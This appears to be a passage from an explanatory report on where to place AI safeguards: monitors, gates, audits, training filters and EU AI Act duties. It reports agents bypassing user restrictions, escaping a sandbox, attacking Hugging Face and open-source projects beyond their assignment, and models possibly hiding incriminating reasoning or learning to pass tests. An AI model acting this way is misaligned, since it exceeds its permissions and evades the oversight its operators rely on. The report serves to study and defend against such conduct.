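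The other two changes apply during operation. A new monitor checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions, including the model's actions and the monitor's interventions.

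These two changes depend on each other, because a user can't make a good decision about a paused session without knowing what the model has done. Even then, the user may be too willing to continue, as Anthropic's testers were with dangerous commands. But an occasional alert that gives a reason may get more attention than a long series of routine requests. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

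### How strong is the evidence?

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and that the ones they missed were all low severity.

This is encouraging, but it is hard to know how much the safeguards improved. OpenAI doesn't report the number of replays, the catch rates before and after the changes, or the rate of false alarms. The model also didn't necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour, because its choices are partly random and OpenAI could not recreate each environment perfectly. If the model behaves well in a replay, the monitor has nothing to catch. OpenAI also doesn't say whether it replayed any incidents that it hadn't used to design the safeguards. If it didn't, the safeguards may do better on these incidents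 than on new ones.

The severity ratings need some caution too. In one missed case, the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop in its computing environment, but the command timed out before taking effect. The rating may still be fair, since only one environment was at risk, but counting harmful outcomes would understate the attempt's risk.

OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks between when it began restoring access and when it published its account. It didn't report how many sessions that covers. Even 100 sessions without a serious failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Because OpenAI made several changes together, nobody can tell from this record how much of the improvement came from the training, the monitor or more attentive users.

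OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives a related comparison of how often GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, took misaligned actions. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its internal traffic, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had each model produce a new one while another model simulated the tools. OpenAI's monitor then checked the new turns for misaligned actions that a user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

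| Model | Serious flags | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73 | 0.135% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 34 | 0.063% |

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, it compares two models under one monitor, so it doesn't provide the comparison missing from the July account, which is of the same model with and without the new safeguards. One turn may also be much shorter than a run that lasts for days.

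The flags also depended on the models' chain-of-thought, where OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. Some of the decline in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that is harder to detect. METR (2026) had raised this possibility in June, after testing Sol. It was reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had found Sol's fairly open misbehaviour, but warned that a much cleaner record in later models might mean they had learned to evade detection. METR considers it impossible to check for this with ordinary pre-release tests, because checking requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

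### What a test based on an incident can miss

OpenAI used the same approach after a more serious incident in July, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI took some of the test's hardest tasks and hid a second copy of each answer in the surrounding infrastructure. A well-behaved model should leave that copy alone, even if it can't solve the task. According to OpenAI, Sol at its highest reasoning setting mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did.

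OpenAI had not built training tasks specifically to imitate this test, so Astra's result suggests that it learned something more general than how to pass. But UK AISI based another test on different incidents, in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. In this simulation, Astra attacked projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited it. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, so these rates may not apply to real use. Even so, the zero on OpenAI's test doesn't establish that Astra respects boundaries in general. A developer should probably collect incidents from other companies as well as its own.

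### Extending the monitor to other runs

In July, OpenAI still had gaps in its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every run with tools. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that after a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June about agents in an evaluation, the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation.

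By August, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol. Probes screen every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough checks. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a better default than June's because the teams are now expected to pause when they are unsure. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computation as the model activity it covers.

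OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert and the decision to pause each take the full 30 minutes, the run continues for an hour after detection. The long-running model took about an hour to find a way out of its sandbox, so OpenAI's new rules for isolating runs from the internet remain essential even with the monitor in place.

In September, OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers who use Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that this monitoring may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks. In ChatGPT and the coding product Codex, users may be able to review a paused task and continue. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* advises them to leave it stopped if they can't tell whether continuing is appropriate. In other companies' software that uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface,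 a stopped conversation cannot resume.

This monitor runs alongside the agent and doesn't hold each action for review. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns developers that an action may already be complete when the monitor identifies a problem, and that stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. Some API requests produce only an alert, with no automatic stop. The monitor has a reasonable chance of catching a model in time if it spends an hour looking for a way out, but could easily be too late for one that does harm within seconds. OpenAI therefore tells developers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

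## How should a safeguard be assigned to a stage?

Human approval suits consequential actions because a person can refuse an action before it happens but may have no way to remedy it afterwards. Developers and companies can use the same kind of reasoning to assign any safeguard to a stage.

### Five criteria

To prevent a harm, someone has to recognise that it is coming while they can still do something about it. Every harm therefore has a window for action. The window opens when the information needed to recognise the harm exists, and closes when nobody can prevent or repair the harm any more. A safeguard has to act within this window, through someone who controls the relevant part of the system, and at a reasonable cost. This leads to five questions:

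1. When does the needed information exist?
2. Can anyone reverse the harm?
3. Does a single run reveal it?
4. Who controls the system at that point?
5. What does the safeguard cost per run?

A developer can list the subjects for a data filter before training begins, but nobody can know whether the report-writing agent will open the financial data until the run has started. A safeguard can stop the agent's email only before the agent sends it, whereas the company may be able to correct a wrongly refused refund months later by paying it.

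If one run doesn't reveal the harm, a safeguard can identify it only after enough runs have taken place, which is sometimes too late to prevent it. When a triage rule clears a lung cancer patient who later dies, for example, the hospital learns of the mistake only from the death. To prevent such deaths, the hospital has to act earlier on a less reliable signal, for instance by having doctors review more patients, and accept more false alarms.

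Who controls each part of an AI system can change during the system's life. The developer of a hosted model controls its weights, its classifiers and access to it, while a company that runs an agent on the model controls the agent's permissions and the gates on its tools. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them controls all of these for their own copy.

The number of runs matters because a change in training has a fixed cost, whereas a gate adds a cost to every run. If, for illustration, the training change costs $200,000 and the gate costs 2 cents per run, the gate is cheaper up to 10 million runs. This comparison leaves out that a change in the weights also affects users who would have been better off without it.

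The answers may point to different stages. Of the 15 families of security controls in RAND's guide, 11 appear in all four of its phases. RAND says the repetition is intentional because developers have to apply the same safeguard differently in each phase. For most harms, it makes sense to choose one stage for the main safeguard and use the others to support it.

### Three harms, three placements

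| Question | Dangerous knowledge in published weights | Improper email | Unequal treatment of customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does the information exist? | Before training | When the agent has read the data and tries to send | After many decisions |
| Can anyone reverse the harm? | No, once others have copies | No | Partly |
| Does one run reveal it? | Often, but only the user sees the run | Yes | No |
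| Who has control? | The developer, until publication | The company | The company |
| What is the cost per run? | None after training | A short check, sometimes a person's time | Very little, for counting outcomes |
| Main safeguard | Filtering of training data | Gate on external emails | Audit across runs |

Developers lose control of a model's weights when they publish them, so the main safeguard against dangerous knowledge has to be in the weights themselves. Evaluation before publication should include what strangers could later do with the model, such as fine-tuning it, giving it documents or connecting it to a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use documents that someone supplied. If that weakness made a more capable model dangerous, the developer could keep the weights private and rely on classifiers.

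The email needs a gate during operation because sending the same report may be harmless with one recipient and a serious breach with another. Training can make the agent propose fewer bad emails, and test runs with invented recipients can show whether the gate holds the emails it should. A monthly audit can find routes that nobody thought to guard, such as the public folder.

Unequal refund rates show up only across many customers. The company can repay the people it wrongly refused, though some will have given up on the company by then. It can also look for part of this fault before launch by giving the agent the same 1,000 requests in English and in Spanish. Because the requests differ only in language, a consistent gap in approval rates would be hard to explain by anything else. But real requests may differ in ways that the invented pairs don't, for example in the receipts people attach,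 so the company still has to audit real decisions.

The audit also requires information about which group each customer belongs to. Language is easy to record, but data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, makes this kind of audit easier. Previously, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk AI systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this exception to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. They may rely on it only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendment doesn't require these organisations to look for bias.

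### What a gate and an audit would each save

Sometimes either a gate or an audit would be possible, and a rough calculation can show which would leave the lower cost.

Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a company carries out a million runs in a year and that 50 of them would each cause $50,000 of harm, for a total of $2.5 million. A gate would stop 80% of the harmful runs and raise 5,000 false alarms at $5 each. An audit would find 95% of the harmful runs, but the company could recover only part of each loss. The remaining costs are:

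**with the gate: H × (1 − c) + F × k**

**with the audit: H × (1 − d × r)**

H is the total harm without a safeguard, c is the share of that harm that the gate stops, F is the number of false alarms, and k is the cost of each false alarm. For the audit, d is the share of harmful runs it finds, and r is the share of the losses from those runs that the company can recover.

| Safeguard | Calculation | Remaining cost |
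|---|---|---|
| None | 50 × $50,000 | $2,500,000 |
| Gate | $2,500,000 × 0.2 + 5,000 × $5 | $525,000 |
| Audit, 20% recoverable | $2,500,000 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.2) | $2,025,000 |
| Audit, 90% recoverable | $2,500,000 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.9) | $362,500 |
| Gate and audit, 20% recoverable | $500,000 × 0.81 + $25,000 | $430,000 |
| Gate and audit, 90% recoverable | $500,000 × 0.145 + $25,000 | $97,500 |

The audit finds more of the harmful runs than the gate, but it is the better choice only if the company can recover more than about 83% of each loss, the point at which the two safeguards leave the same cost. The company can probably recover far less than that after a leaked report, but it may recover more after a wrongly refused refund. The rows for both safeguards together are based on the assumption that the audit finds 95% of the runs the gate missed. In practice it might find fewer, because both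 could miss the same kinds of runs.

The example leaves out the cost of running each safeguard. When 20% of the loss is recoverable, the gate's advantage is $1.5 million, so it would still be better if it cost up to $1.50 more per run than the audit. When 90% is recoverable, the audit's advantage is only about 16 cents per run, and a modest difference in running costs could reverse the result. The example also ignores the work of investigating the audit's false alarms. It assumes that an agent blocked by the gate doesn't find another harmful route, though Ray's experiments suggest that some would.

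A company that couldn't survive one very large loss may reasonably choose the gate even if the audit costs less on average. If customers or strangers bear the $50,000, a company that counts only its own costs will spend too little on either safeguard.

The most important omission is the audit's effect on later runs. Suppose the company audits the first quarter's runs and makes a change that prevents half of the harmful runs in the rest of the year. If 20% of each loss is recoverable, the remaining cost falls from $2.025 million to about $1.27 million. If the change prevented every later case, the remaining cost would be about $506,000, slightly less than with the gate, and the company would keep benefiting in following years. But the change made after an audit may well be a new gate, in which case the savings should be credited to both the audit and the gate.

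### Is safety a property of the model?

A dispute about how much training can achieve also centers on where the needed information exists. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, we can't ask whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it.

Their main example is phishing, in which fraudulent emails persuade people to open a malicious link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the web page or the attachment, which the model doesn't receive. A model could be guaranteed never to write a phishing email only if it refused to write emails at all. Disinformation raises the same problem, because a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

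Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners work whether a person or a model wrote the message. They still want testers to attack models, but mainly to warn defenders early of what attackers will soon be able to do. They also think detecting misuse afterwards is much easier than building safety into a model. An analyst can examine hundreds of requests from one account, and perhaps the attack that followed, while a model has to handle each request as it comes.

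They accept that developers should train models to refuse requests for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, agrees with a number of their points but rejects the general rule. He argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system or the context of use. In his view, choosing between them takes skill and careful thought, and blanket statements that rule out either option don't help.

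The five criteria support Cullen's position. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about phishing, and about the report-writing agent's email, where the deciding facts are outside the model. Their argument is weaker for dangerous biology. In 2024, they wrote that information on creating pathogens was readily available online, that the hard steps were in the laboratory, and that most of an attacker's questions would be about ordinary biology. Since then, Anthropic has judged that one of its models could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon. The filtering experiments have also shown that developers can remove a field of knowledge without a measurable loss of unrelated abilities. Legitimate biologists do lose a useful tool, as Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies, but that loss may be worth accepting for models whose weights are published.

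Agents also have more context than the models Narayanan and Kapoor described. An agent that builds the fake web page, writes the email and sends it has the whole scheme in its trajectory, so a well-trained model could recognise the scheme and refuse. A careful attacker could divide the work between separate sessions, and their argument would then apply again.

Their case for retrospective detection relies partly on the claim that real-time AI assessment cannot match patient human analysis. Anthropic's test of approval requests does not refute this claim, even though a classifier blocked dangerous commands far more often than people did. The people in that test were judging single requests in the middle of other work, which is very different from studying an account's history.

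Intimate images of real people are a borderline case. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed them as an exception to their rule, then corrected themselves, because a model can't determine whether the person consented. Developers can avoid the problem by making the model refuse to generate any nudity, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a worthwhile tradeoff.

The European Union has prohibited AI systems that generate such images without consent since 2 December 2026. The prohibition covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers other systems if generating these images is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider hasn't taken adequate measures to prevent it. The regulation's introductory text suggests measures from several stages, including data cleaning, refusal training, output filters and abuse detection. If the system is meant for making intimate images, the measures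 should include a way to collect and demonstrate consent, which supplies the information the model lacks. When someone gets around the safeguards, the provider's obligations depend partly on how it released the system, for example as open source. This approach seems sensible because it considers both the missing information and the provider's control.

### When the stages merge

Choosing a stage is harder when a developer starts using a model before its training ends. For example, staff might write code with a snapshot while training continues on a newer copy. Their sessions count as operation because the snapshot's weights don't change, and they need gates and monitors like any other use. If the developer replaces the snapshot every week, an evaluation of the first one provides little evidence about the fourth.

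Training can also have consequences normally expected only in operation. If practice tasks give an agent access to the internet, its mistakes can affect real people, as they did in some evaluations. The protection a run needs therefore depends less on the name of the stage than on whether the weights are changing and whether the model can reach anything outside its sandbox. A training run with access to real email accounts needs a gate on email as much as the company's agent does.

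The stages are even harder to separate with continual learning, in which a model's weights change while it serves users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that learns whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. If an agent saves notes instead, someone can delete a harmful note, but there is no reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

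CodeBot could become less safe without anyone attacking it. Its users sometimes object when it refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate reason. If CodeBot learns from their satisfaction, it may learn to give way whenever someone objects. It could also learn how to attack software from honest security researchers. After six months, the model in use would no longer be the one that was tested before release.

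One proposed remedy is a drift bound, a limit on how far the model may move from the version that evaluators tested before someone has to test it again. A simple version uses the share of runs, δ, in which the changed model would behave differently from the tested one on the same tasks:

**failure rate now ≤ failure rate of the tested version + δ**

Suppose the tests support a failure rate of at most 1%, and each week's learning changes the behaviour in at most 0.1% of runs. After a year, δ, the share of runs in which the behaviour has changed, could be as high as 5.2%, so the old tests would only support a failure rate of at most 6.2%. The true rate might not have risen, but the developer couldn't know that without new tests. δ is hard to measure because the changes that matter most may affect only rare requests.

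The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that such a model, if tested continuously, could learn from the tests how to pass them. A developer could avoid this by testing a frozen copy and then discarding it. The developer could also collect the updates and release them together after each round of tests. The model would adapt more slowly, but users would again have the version that evaluators had examined.

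The Initiative also suggests keeping detailed logs of what the model has learned and checking whether the internal mechanisms behind its refusals survive each update. Such checks could be quicker than repeating every test and might give earlier warning, but existing methods for examining models are mostly designed for fixed weights. In January 2026, the Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models, so there was some time to develop these tools.

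### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU AI Act sets out duties for logging, human oversight and monitoring after release in separate articles. These duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I. An agent that only writes and emails business reports would probably not be high-risk.

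| Duty | What it covers | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (Article 12) | Automatic records throughout the system's life | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Supervision and intervention during use | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Performance and compliance across the system's life | 2 August 2026 |

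The official text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires logs to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, support post-market monitoring, and let organisations that use the system monitor its operation. People can therefore use the same records for live monitoring and later audits. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors aren't enough when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation or oversight. For example, a log of email approvals should also record what information the approver had.

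Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists powers to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. Supervision in operation is partly a task for the system's designers, because before the system goes on sale the provider must build in the necessary measures or identify measures for the user organisation to implement.

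Article 14 doesn't generally require approval before each action, and it sets no time limit for stopping the system. But it does require oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy, so a regulator might well consider a slow stop button inadequate. The rule for remote biometric identification comes closer to requiring prior approval, because at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before an organisation acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

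According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must systematically collect and analyse data on how their systems perform, and use it to evaluate whether the systems still meet the Act's requirements. This monitoring suits harms like unequal treatment. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, part of the Act's introductory text, also describes such monitoring as important for systems that continue to "learn" in use. A change to a system like CodeBot could count as a substantial modification if it wasn't foreseen in the original assessment and affected the system's compliance. The logs are meant to help identify such modifications.

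The logging and oversight requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it has since updated, only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared by October.

The postponement doesn't cover Article 72, which therefore applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. The article will probably have little practical effect for now, because the postponement does cover the requirements that providers are supposed to check and most of the rules on which systems count as high-risk. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, is due by 2 September 2027.

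Systems on the market before the new dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company that buys a high-risk system before the rules apply could therefore use it for years without the logs or stop controls a later buyer would get. The company would be wise to ask for them in the contract.
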